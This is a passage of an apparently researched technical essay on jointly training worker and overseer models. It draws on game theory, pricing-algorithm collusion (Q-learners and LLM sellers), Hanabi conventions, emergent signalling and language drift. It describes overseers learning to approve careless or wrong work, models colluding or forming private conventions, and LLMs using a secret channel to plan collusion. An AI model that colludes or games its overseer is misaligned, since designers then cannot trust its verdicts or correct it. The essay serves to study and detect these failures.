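Leaving out the second term means that no update directly targets the verdicts. They may still change, because every update to the answers changes the weights that also produce the verdicts. Some rewards also change with the worker's habits, even when the verdicts aren't trained directly. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the majority. Hwang and Hwang analyse a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and they hold that reward fixed when they compute each update.

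Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and another wrong answer 25%. If each answer's reward equals its share, the average reward is 0.345. Answers with above-average rewards become more common, so the leading wrong answer grows and, at first, the right one grows very slightly. The leader's growth then raises the average above the right answer's share, and the right answer starts to disappear. Hwang and Hwang prove that, with only weak encouragement to explore, almost every starting point ends with the model converging on whichever answer was most common at the start. Stronger exploration can keep the right answer among the samples, but if it treats all answers alike, it never changes their order, so a wrong answer that starts ahead stays ahead.

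Such training can still help for a while. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports early gains when the model's confidence matches its correctness, followed by collapse.

### When every player gets the same payoff

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense. Such games can still go wrong because they often have several stable outcomes. A stable outcome is usually defined as a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

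*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that the best joint behaviour in a common-payoff game is always an equilibrium. If one player could gain by changing its behaviour, every player would gain, so the original behaviour couldn't have been the best. But the game may also have other equilibria, which can be worse than the best one by any amount.

For example, suppose a worker and an overseer share a score that depends on how many problems they really solve and how long they take. The numbers are again invented.

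| | Overseer checks the working | Overseer skims |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker shows full working** | 10 | 4 |
| **Worker gives a bare answer** | 0 | 6 |

If the worker gives bare answers and the overseer checks the working, the overseer keeps sending the answers back until time runs out, and the pair scores 0. If the worker shows full working and the overseer only skims, the working wastes time and the pair scores 4 instead of 6. The pairings that score 10 and 6 are therefore both stable. From 6, the score falls to 4 if only the worker changes and to 0 if only the overseer does.

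The outcome depends on where the two models start. Checking raises the expected reward only if the worker shows its working more than half the time, and showing the working raises it only if the overseer checks more than one time in six. If the worker starts by showing its working 20% of the time and the overseer by checking 10% of the time, the worker learns to show less, the overseer learns to check less, and they settle at 6. An untrained overseer may well start out lenient, as Hu and Chong's reviewer did.

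Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied simulated learners in games of this kind. In one game, each of two learners picks one of three actions. Both get 10 if they both pick the first or both pick the third, and 2 if they both pick the second. If one picks the first and the other the third, both get a penalty. All other combinations give 0. Early on, each learner's partner acts more or less at random, so with a penalty of 100, the first and third actions average −30, while the second averages about 0.7. Both learners come to prefer the second action and almost always end up with 2 instead of 10. The smaller the penalty, the more often they get 10.

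In a second game, the learners improve at every step and still miss the best result. The highest score is 11, but the two actions needed to reach it are disastrous if only one learner chooses them. The pair first settles on a combination worth 5. One learner then finds a change that raises the score to 6, the other responds with one that raises it to 7, and they stay there. To leave, one or both would have to experiment several times in a row, and they experiment less and less as training goes on.

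Seeing each other's actions didn't help the learners much. But in a version of the first game with a smaller penalty, Claus and Boutilier got the best outcome by having each learner favour actions that would give a high reward if the partner cooperated, weighted by how likely cooperation seemed. Learners that see only their own actions and rewards can't use this method.

Gradient training has the same weakness. Peshkin and colleagues prove that a strict equilibrium, in which any player who changes alone lowers the reward, is a local optimum for gradient learning, so every small step away from it makes the reward worse. The outcomes worth 10 and 6 in the table are both strict equilibria. In their own test, however, the learners escaped a poor outcome that was not strict. One learner could take a safe 5 or enter a second stage, where the pair got 10 for matching actions and −10 for mismatched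 ones. The learners typically moved towards the safe 5 at first, but in all ten runs they ended close to 10. The safe outcome was not strict because the second learner's choice didn't affect the score while the first played safe. The first learner never quite stopped entering the second stage, and those rare visits were enough to teach the second one to be predictable.

More recent results are mostly about reaching some equilibrium. In *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) identify learning rules that lead players to an equilibrium in both cooperative games and games of pure conflict, even if the players don't know which kind they are in. This is useful for stability, but the equilibrium they reach may not be the best one. Garrido-Merchán adds that independent learners who keep experimenting tend to settle on whatever is safest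 with an unpredictable partner, even when another outcome gives a higher reward.

In this kind of failure, the worker and overseer lose along with the designer, so it isn't collusion. It also needs a different remedy. More experimentation or a stricter starting overseer may lift a pair from 6 to 10. But if the shared reward is approval, more experimentation only helps the pair discover sooner that the overseer can pass everything.

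### Rewards tied to the truth

The argument for leniency depends on rewarding approval itself. If the overseer is rewarded only for verdicts that match ground truth, its average reward in the two-answer example is p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b). Raising the false approval rate b by one point then lowers the reward by 0.7 points, the same amount by which it raised J before. If the reward puts weight w on approval and 1 − w on accuracy, the effect is (1 − p)(2w − 1), so raising b increases the reward only when w is above 0.5. An overseer trained on accuracy can still approve wrong work because it can't see the errors, as in the first example, where it approves the 10% of careful work that is wrong.

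If both models share a reward that is itself ground truth, training pushes them toward what the designer wants, but only on what the reward measures. Suppose both earn 1 when the overseer approves a right answer and 0 in every other case. Approving a wrong answer then earns the same as rejecting it, so the overseer maximizes its reward by approving every answer that has any chance of being right. The designer needs to make rejecting a probably wrong answer earn more than approving it. If approving a wrong answer earns −1 instead of 0, the overseer does better to approve only answers that are more likely right than wrong. Another option is to allow a further attempt after a rejection, as in the mathematics experiment by Feng and colleagues. If the next attempt is the last and has a 30% chance of being right, the overseer earns more on average by rejecting any answer with less than a 30% chance.

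None of this protects a rule that the reward leaves out. In *PROVE*, two agents judge each other's work, and each earns 10 points when its own verdict is correct and another 10 when its partner's verdict is correct. Their instructions also require them to base each verdict on the partner's complete, unedited log, but these points don't depend on whether they do. Two agents that do good work can earn all of these points while ignoring the rule.

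Designers usually have ground truth for only some of the work. Suppose a designer audits a random 10% of verdicts, and rewards the overseer for accuracy on those and for approval on the rest. If the overseer can't tell which verdicts will be audited, this amounts to w = 0.9, and the overseer approves everything. An audited verdict would have to count at least 45 times as much as an unaudited one to bring w down to 1/6, where the worker in the first example becomes careful again. Giving the overseer no reward for unaudited verdicts is much simpler.

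Without audits, the designer can't tell whether the overseer is accepting wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a frozen overseer that accepts all right answers and some wrong ones. The worker's objective depends only on the total acceptance rate, so if that rate rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 20% to 40%, the reward goes up even though right answers fall from 40% to 36% of the total. If the overseer gives the same verdicts in a world where every accepted answer is right and in one where some are wrong, the training record, including every answer, verdict and weight, is the same in both. No monitor that uses only this record can tell the two worlds apart. For the same reason, no correction based on it can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of right answers. Audits can distinguish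 the two worlds by ruling one out.

The proof covers a frozen overseer, but the reasoning carries over to joint training, where the verdicts can change as well as the work. Dash and colleagues train their self-grading model on examples with "gold" labels, which are known in advance, and "replay" labels, which come from the model's own votes on its recent answers when those votes are lopsided enough. Replay examples keep the verifier's training close to the mistakes the worker is currently making, but if the model has already become too lenient, the replay labels will be too lenient as well. Only the gold labels add information about the truth from outside the model.

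## Experiments with pricing algorithms

The theory of joint training shows what behavior a reward encourages in two models, but not whether real learning programs come to behave that way. Researchers have studied this question closely in programs that set prices. Two rival sellers can both earn more, at their customers' expense, if neither undercuts the other. The experiments test whether programs that exchange no messages learn not to undercut each other.

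### Two Q-learners in one market

Most of these programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can meet and a column for each action it can take. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that follows from taking that action in that situation, with later profit counting for less. After each round, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

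new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

Here α is the learning rate, and δ, the discount factor, is how much a unit of profit is worth if it comes one round later. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 6. The program earns 0.35 and lands in a situation whose best estimate is 6.2. Together these give a value of 0.35 + 0.95 × 6.2 = 6.24, so the cell rises to about 6.04. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate in its current row, but it sometimes picks at random, less often as training goes on. Because the formula includes the next situation, the program can learn that an action that raises profit now will reduce it later.

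*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies two Q-learners that sell similar products in a simulated market. Each unit costs 1 to make, and each seller picks one of 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. The cheaper seller gets more customers, but not all of them. Sellers that maximized only their current-round profit would settle at about 1.47, the competitive price, where neither can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.93, the monopoly price, which raises each firm's profit from 0.223 to 0.338 a round. But if one seller cuts its price to about 1.66 while the other stays at 1.93, the first earns 0.41 in that round and the second only 0.20.

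Each seller remembers only the two prices from the previous round. With 15 prices to choose from, that makes 225 possible situations and 3,375 cells, one for each combination of situation and price. A session ends when neither seller's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. With mid-range settings, a session takes about 850,000 rounds.

Calvano and colleagues measure the result by the profit gain,

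Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they do as well as a monopolist. An average profit of 0.32, for instance, is a gain of about 85%. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions each, and the average gain was always between 70% and 90%. At the combination they examined most closely it was 85%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

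### How a threat holds prices up

In a game played only once, a seller facing a high-priced rival should undercut. If the game repeats, the rival can retaliate, which can make undercutting unprofitable. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) uses a simpler market. Sixty customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, as long as the price is no higher than 4. Production costs nothing, and sellers with the same price split the customers. Two sellers who both charge 4 earn 120 each. If one drops to 3, it gets all the customers and earns 180.

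Suppose both sellers follow the rule that Werner's most successful algorithms learned. Each charges 4 if both charged 4 or both charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise charges 1. If one seller cuts its price to 3, both charge 1 in the next round, earning 30 each, and then return to 4. Compared with staying at 4, the cheater gains 60 in the first round and loses 90 in the second. With δ at 0.95, that loss is worth 85.5, so cheating costs 25.5 overall. It would be profitable only if δ were below two-thirds.

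Economists usually use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments of this kind. This definition is narrower than the earlier one for a worker and an overseer, which doesn't require a threat.

To test whether their sellers' prices rested on such a threat, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair had settled, forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, and then let both return to their learned strategies. The other seller responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, from the shared 1.78 to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The seller forced to cut also priced low in that round, although its rival's last price was still high, so its strategy already took the rival's response into account. Both then returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven rounds. The first seller lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average,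 and more than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

High prices alone wouldn't have shown this. Two sellers may both charge 1.78 because neither has learned that a price cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning firms produced less than competitive firms would, and so kept prices up, even when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Such firms can't punish a rival, so their high prices look like a failure to learn.

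Calvano and colleagues ran the same check on their own sellers. Without memory, the profit gain almost disappeared. It also shrank as the sellers put less weight on future profits, falling to 16% at a δ of 0.35. Rounding the competitive price up to the nearest allowed price would by itself give about 12%. The gain rose slightly at still lower values of δ, which the researchers attributed to a side effect on the speed of learning.

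### Sellers that see less, and human sellers

These sellers know exactly what their rival charged. In many markets, a seller sees only an uncertain sign of its rival's price, such as a drop in its own sales, which could also come from weak demand. In 2021, the same team extended the experiment to this situation, which economists call imperfect monitoring. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), Q-learners given enough time again kept prices up with punishments that faded over several rounds.

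In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) let each seller see only its own past prices. The sellers still earned profits above the competitive level, because each learned to punish itself for cutting its price. This result undermines the economist Joseph Harrington's suggestion that, in a market this simple, the law could forbid algorithms from basing their prices on a rival's past prices.

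Pricing algorithms can also collude when they set prices in turn rather than at the same time. In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Q-learners that take turns reach stable collusive prices if they have few prices to choose from. With more prices available, they increasingly fall into price cycles that are still above the competitive level.

Werner compared algorithms with people in the market of sixty customers, where the competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. The people played three games, of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, against new opponents each time. Average market prices were as follows.

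| Market | People, first game | People, third game | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.14 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three sellers | 1.57 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, the algorithms colluded almost perfectly and did better than experienced people. With three, people caught up by the last game. In 81% of the two-seller runs and 63% of the three-seller runs, the algorithms' strategies made cheating unprofitable. The comparison favors the algorithms in one respect, because they had far more practice. With the settings used for the two-seller figure, the share of random prices falls to 1% only after about 460 million rounds, whereas the people played 53 rounds in all.

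Markets that mixed people and algorithms were less worrying. One person and one algorithm reached about the same prices as two people. Replacing one of three people with an algorithm seems to have made the market more competitive. The average price was 1.32, compared with 1.86 for three people, though the difference was only weakly significant. So the algorithms colluded best with each other. Werner notes that a study of German fuel stations found a similar pattern.

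### Objections to the Q-learning results

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argue in *Artificial Collusion* that these experiments give no reason for alarm. They object, among other things, that the strategies take too long to settle. This takes hundreds of thousands of rounds, but with a discount factor δ of 0.95, rounds after the hundredth carry only about 0.6% of the weight in a seller's objective. Measured by that objective, the seller gains almost nothing from the collusion it eventually learns.

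The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that both firms have to use the same algorithm, with the same settings and list of prices, and start it at the same moment. They also have to keep using it, even though the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it. Den Boer and colleagues suspect that firms would need an old-fashioned cartel agreement to arrange all this.

Calvano and colleagues concede that the time scale is an open issue. They reply that profits begin to rise long before the strategies settle, and that firms could train their algorithms mostly in a simulator before using them in a real market. Neither reply explains why independent firms would choose matching algorithms.

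Den Boer and colleagues also dispute that the response to a forced price cut is evidence of collusion, because strategies that aren't collusive can produce the same fall and recovery. In their simulations with only two allowed prices, a substantial share of the high prices didn't come from reward-and-punishment strategies. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use as a benchmark a seller that never punishes and just picks the most profitable response to its rival's last price. That seller also lowers its price after a cut, by 0.29 to 0.44 for each 1 that the rival took off. Q-learners in Calvano's market lowered theirs by 1.3 for each 1, and the cut lost money. The response therefore looks like punishment, at least in that market, but this doesn't address the complaint about time.

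Another explanation for high prices is incomplete exploration. Suppose a seller tries a price of 1.50 a few times early on, in rounds when its rival is trying very low prices. It underestimates what 1.50 can earn and stops trying it, so it never corrects the mistake. If both sellers make such mistakes, both keep their prices high, although either would earn more by cutting its price. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Abada and Lambin, who suggest insufficient exploration as one cause of seemingly collusive prices. They also cite Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who found that prices became competitive when the program calculated after each round what its other prices would have earned.

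Tran and Yu found a clear case of this in a simulated financial market, where random orders from other traders make it hard to see what a rival did. Q-learning traders held back their orders almost as much as a cartel would, closing 86% of the gap between competition and a cartel. But when Tran and Yu forced one trader to order more, it gained, and its rival never reacted. Random noise had made large orders look unprofitable early on, so both traders had stopped placing them. The same learning method can therefore produce punishment in one market and an uncorrected mistake in another, and profits alone are not enough to tell them apart.

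Collusion also tends to break down when an algorithm meets a new rival. Calvano and colleagues took algorithms whose strategies had settled, paired them with rivals from other sessions, and turned off random exploration. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its old level. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, also cited by den Boer and colleagues, found that collusion broke down when they moved algorithms from a training environment to a new market.

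Werner's results suggest that this depends on which algorithms a firm picks. Among the best performers in three-seller markets, about half used longer punishments. Most of those punishments followed a path that appeared only once, so an algorithm trained separately would be unlikely to recognize it. In two-seller markets, however, the 100 best performers had all learned the same rule, the one in the example above, so any two of them could collude from the first round without having trained together.

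Courthoud's second experiment is based on the idea that collusion requires both algorithms to learn at the same time. An algorithm retrained alone against a rival's fixed strategy learns to exploit a colluding rival but finds no better strategy against a competitive one. Courthoud proposes this as a test for collusion and adds a version that needs only one firm's data. The result seems slightly at odds with a calculation by Calvano and colleagues, in which about half the pairs were already playing their best responses to each other and the average seller could have gained only 0.2%. The two findings can both be true if the gains from retraining are small, or if Courthoud's pairs settled further from equilibrium.

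### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without first training in the market, so the objection about training time mostly doesn't apply. In the first experiment of this kind, Fish and colleagues put two copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, into Calvano's market for 300 rounds. In each round, each copy received its costs, up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself in the previous round. It had no information about the demand formula or about whether its competitor was a program.

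Both versions of the instructions told the model to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. One also told it not to do anything that undermines profitability, while the other added that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs with each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The first version led to much higher prices than the second, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

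Fish and colleagues then looked at the models' notes. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced a model's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the round again. Prices were substantially higher. This is good evidence that the notes influence the price, but not that a rival would have retaliated.

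*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and found a weaker version of the same effect. Garra then tried three remedies: a warning in the instructions that someone was monitoring the market, a deduction from profit that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, and a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. In the table, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

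| Remedy | Instructions that stress profit | Instructions that mention undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Deduction from profit | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The deduction worked better than the warning, even though the models received only their reduced profits and not the formula. Each cell had only seven runs, so the figures are rough. The third seller also takes customers from the other two, so some of its effect is ordinary competition.

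Instructions were even less effective in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper based on experiments with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model still tended to collude when told not to. The researchers could also steer it towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model could not detect the difference in the written reasoning. They conclude that regulators should certify such agents by their behaviour before the agents make market decisions.

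The position paper also argues that simple simulations probably understate the risk, because features such as regular seasons and familiar competitors make real markets more stable. That seems too confident, since real markets differ in how stable they are. When Calvano and colleagues let a seller enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60% and cheating was often profitable.

Tran and Yu question whether language-model sellers enforce their high prices. Fish and colleagues had found that a seller's price tends to follow its rival's previous price, as it would if sellers punished price cuts. But Tran and Yu got the same correlation from a model told to care only about the current round. They prefer to copy a running market, including all future random draws, and force a price cut in one copy. Any difference between the copies must then come from the cut, apart from some noise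 in how the models run.

Tran and Yu tested nine language models that set prices on instructions alone, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller that never punishes would have matched about a third of it. However, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Fish and colleagues report that their main findings hold for GPT-5.2, so the two teams disagree somewhat about how strong the effect is. Tran and Yu's sessions were shorter than the 300 rounds of the original experiment, and in two of them prices were still falling at the end. Some of the other models wrote about price wars but never took part in one. Most also changed their prices relative to costs when the researchers multiplied the currency by ten, which suggests that they were following numerical habits more than a strategy.

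In the experiments most relevant to joint training, Tran and Yu trained small language models with GRPO. The outcome depended on the training partner.

- A model that trained against copies of itself learned to add a fixed amount to its costs. It ended up near the competitive price and ignored its rival.
- A model that trained against a seller which copied its last price learned to keep prices high, but never learned to punish.
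- A model that trained against a seller which kept cheating learned to match each cut.

When the researchers paired the second and third models with copies of themselves, both pairs charged twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the second model's pair, a 10% price cut was profitable because the other copy didn't respond. That pair's high prices were left over from an earlier threat of retaliation that no longer existed. In the third model's pair, the other copy retaliated and the same cut lost money, but this retaliation appeared in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

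A full price war would have worked better for the third model than matching, but the model never learned this on its own. In each training run, it responded to a cheating rival roughly 40,000 times and tried a price war in only 5 to 23 of those responses. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one of every ten responses and trained on the result, the model learned the strategy in every run. Q-learners, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs but needed thirty times as much experience.

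### From sellers to overseers

Sellers have opposed interests in any single round because each gains by undercutting the others. To keep prices up, they need a threat of retaliation, which works only on sellers that take account of later rounds. An overseer that shares in the reward for approval needs no such threat. In the earlier example with a weight of 0.25 on approval, the overseer earns more by passing careless work than by rejecting it, whatever the worker does next. Removing memory and foresight made Calvano's sellers almost competitive, but it would leave this overseer just as lenient.

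Leniency is also much easier to discover than a price war. GRPO learns only from groups in which the attempts differ. If models tried price wars as rarely as Tran and Yu's did, fewer than one in 200 groups of eight attempts would contain one. An overseer that approves 40% of wrong answers gives mixed verdicts in about 98% of groups of that size, so it can learn from nearly every group that approval is rewarded. The small models' failure to learn price wars is therefore little evidence that an overseer rewarded for approval would fail to learn leniency.

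Den Boer and colleagues question synchronised learning between firms because it would be odd for rivals to start identical algorithms at the same moment and stay committed to them. Their doubts don't apply to joint training either, because a single designer does this on purpose and the slow learning is over before anyone uses the models.

The tests for collusion between sellers would miss this kind of leniency. If a researcher forces the overseer to reject one careless piece, both models get less reward in that round and then carry on as before, without retaliation. If the researcher retrains only the overseer, against the same worker and with the same reward, the overseer finds nothing to exploit and goes back to approving careless work. Courthoud's test would therefore classify the pair as competitive. To detect the leniency, a designer has to check the overseer's verdicts on work whose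 quality is already known.

The ranking of Garra's remedies does seem to carry over. Changing what the sellers earned worked better than warning them, and telling an overseer to be strict may likewise do little if training rewards it for approval.

The pricing experiments apply more directly when two models review each other's work and have separate rewards. Suppose both submit faulty work, and each model earns 1 if its own work is approved and 0.2 if it rejects the other's. If both approve, each earns 1, and if both reject, each earns 0.2. A model that rejects while its partner approves earns 1.2, so each has an incentive to reject, much as a seller has an incentive to undercut a competitor. Mutual leniency would then depend on the threat of retaliation, and could develop only if training takes into account how a verdict affects later rewards. Forcing one model to reject its partner's work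 is a useful test here, because a partner that is enforcing the arrangement should respond by rejecting more of that model's work, including good work.

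## Experiments in multi-agent learning: private conventions and signals

When Calvano and colleagues paired their pricing algorithms with rivals from other training runs, most of the extra profit disappeared. Each algorithm had adapted to the rival it trained with, in ways nobody programmed. The same thing happens in cooperative games, where all players share one score. Research on these games provides the best evidence of what models learn about each other when they train together.

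### Hints with private meanings

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order of rank, for a shared score of up to 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. Hints are limited, and the team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card out of order.

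Programs usually learn Hanabi through self-play, in which one program controls both players. They soon develop conventions. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two players' joint behaviour that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make the partner play the leftmost card, whatever its colour.

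Suppose that early in training, one player happens to hint "blue" when the partner's leftmost card is safe to play, and the partner happens to play that card. The score rises, so training makes both actions more likely. After many such rounds, "blue" reliably means "play the leftmost card". Another training run may settle on "red" instead, because many different codes are stable and earn the same score.

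Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how much of a team's score depends on such private meanings. They trained 12 programs with a leading self-play method, varying the network design and the random starting point, and paired every program with every other. Programs averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with partners from other runs. In one mismatched pair, a hint of the fifth colour meant "discard your first card" to the player who gave it and "play your second card" to the player who received it.

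A simpler game shows how other-play works. Two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 in training, but two programs trained separately choose the same lever only one time in nine, so they average 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out. Other-play teaches programs to choose it by shuffling the labels of the nine identical levers separately for each player during training. A player that favours "lever 3" then usually fails to match its partner, so it learns to prefer the 0.9 lever, whose label is never shuffled.

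The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so other-play randomly renames them in every game, separately for each player. A hint of "blue" may arrive as "red", so giving blue alone a special meaning no longer helps. Hu and colleagues also tried training the programs on the extra task of predicting whether a card can be played or discarded, which encourages them to rely on the information they have about the cards.

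| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with the training partner hardly differ, so the private meanings were unnecessary for a high score. Self-play produced them only because nothing in training discouraged them. Other-play doesn't remove every convention. Renaming the colours can't break a rule such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card", and one of the other-play programs had learned that rule.

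### Cross-play as a test

In a cross-play test, researchers record the score of each pairing in a table, with a row for each program as first player and a column for each as second player. They then measure the gap between the average score on the diagonal, where each program plays with its training partner, and the average of the other cells.

The result depends on how different the partners are. The 20 people Hu and colleagues recruited from a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play program and 9.15 with a leading self-play program. That self-play program had averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its scores with those partners were a poor guide to how it would do with people.

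Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether such near-copies can stand in for programs that different teams write. They trained 22 versions of an other-play program for a game called Yokai and kept the 11 that played well with their own partners. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between copies of the same version and 4.85 between copies of different versions, so changing only the random starting point was about as strict a test as changing the code. The result is reassuring, but it covers one game and one training method, and that method was designed to prevent private conventions.

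Other-play looks weaker with more players. According to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), other-play programs for three-player Hanabi averaged 23.98 points when all players came from the same training run but 17.36 when each came from a different run. The paper's newer method, which starts from players that use no conventions, has a much smaller gap.

Not every shared task produces private conventions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five separate self-play runs did about as well with drivers from other runs as with their own partners. Driving may leave fewer arbitrary choices than Hanabi. But separate runs can also do well together because they learned the same convention, as Werner's two-seller pricing algorithms did.

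### Messages and their effects

Unlike Hanabi's hints, which start with an official meaning, the symbols in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) meant nothing at first. Two programs had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each knew only what the items were worth to itself. They took turns proposing a split until one accepted the other's proposal. If they ran out of turns, neither got anything. With each proposal, a program could also send a string of symbols, which wasn't binding and didn't directly affect either program's payoff. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

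Cao and colleagues varied whether the partner could see the proposals, the symbols, both or neither. They also compared programs rewarded only for the value of their own items with programs rewarded for the combined value of both programs' items. The table shows the joint reward as a share of the highest possible.

| Reward | Partner sees neither | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
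| Value of own items | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Sum of both values | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The self-interested programs did not use the symbols to communicate. They mostly repeated a single one, and when they could not see each other's proposals, they took turns claiming everything. Programs with a shared reward did use the symbols to communicate. In one game, the pool held four peppers, five cherries and a strawberry. The first program at first planned to keep the cherries and the strawberry, a split worth 72 to the pair. After the second sent "6 6 6 4 7 4", the first gave up the strawberry, which was worth 9 to it and 10 to its partner. This raised the total to 73, the maximum.

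To find out what the symbols meant, Cao and colleagues trained another program to guess the players' hidden values from the messages. It guessed the second player's values correctly 81% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but the first player's only 26%, because the second player had become the speaker and the first the listener. When one program trained with a group of five partners, the code differed from partner to partner. Correlations between how often any two partners used each pair of symbols ranged from about −0.23 to 0.27.

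Communication helped only slightly, since programs with a shared reward already reached 0.95 without it. The self-interested programs' failure to communicate fits an older result in economics that cheap talk breaks down once interests diverge far enough. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated games would change this, because a player could then punish a partner for misleading it. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) mentions similar failures in games where individual and group interests conflict over many steps. A worker and an overseer with a shared reward are in the same position as the programs that learned to communicate.

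It is easy to see communication where there is none, however. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate positive signalling, in which a message is related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, in which the message changes what the receiver does. They trained pairs of programs on small games with partly conflicting interests and new payoffs every round. Each program could send a symbol before acting. A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between a sender's message m and its next action a:

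SC = sum over all a and m of p(a, m) × log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) × p(m)) ].

Speaker consistency is zero if a speaker's message gives no clue to its action. In games with two actions per player, it averaged 0.202, which looks like communication. Lowe and colleagues then replaced every message with a random symbol before delivery, so that no message could have any effect. Speaker consistency was still 0.198, because a single network produced both the action and the message, which made the message correlated with the planned action. With separate networks, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

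Lowe and colleagues recommend a causal test, in which the researcher changes only the message and checks whether the receiver acts differently. In their experiment, the message had almost no effect in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

By this standard, Cao's 81% is evidence only of signalling. But Cao's shared-reward agents scored higher when they could exchange symbols than when they couldn't, which Lowe and colleagues accept as a strong sign of real communication. The same caution applies to a worker and an overseer. Suppose most approved programs contain the comment "handles all leap years". The comment may influence the overseer, or it may just be common in programs that would pass anyway. To find out, a designer can delete the comment from some programs and compare the verdicts.

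Plans in plain English can mislead in the same way. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of language models a secret channel during a group task and compared what they wrote with what they did. Some models planned to collude in text but then often chose actions that weren't collusive, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". These were off-the-shelf models with no joint training, so the result provides little evidence about how collusion develops, but it is a good reason to measure actions as well as messages.

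### Language drift

Models that start out with ordinary English can lose it when they train together. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) took two programs already trained on human translations, one from French to English and the other from English to German, and trained them together to translate French into German through English. The first program's reward was the probability that the second, given the first's English, assigned to the correct German sentence, so nothing in the reward required the English to be correct.

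They scored both steps with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | German result | English in between |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 16.30 | 27.18 |
| Second program only | 22.37 | 27.18 |
| Both programs | 24.51 | 12.38 |
| Both, with a reward for fluent English | 27.67 | 23.60 |
| Both, with rewards for fluency and for matching a picture | 28.08 | 24.75 |

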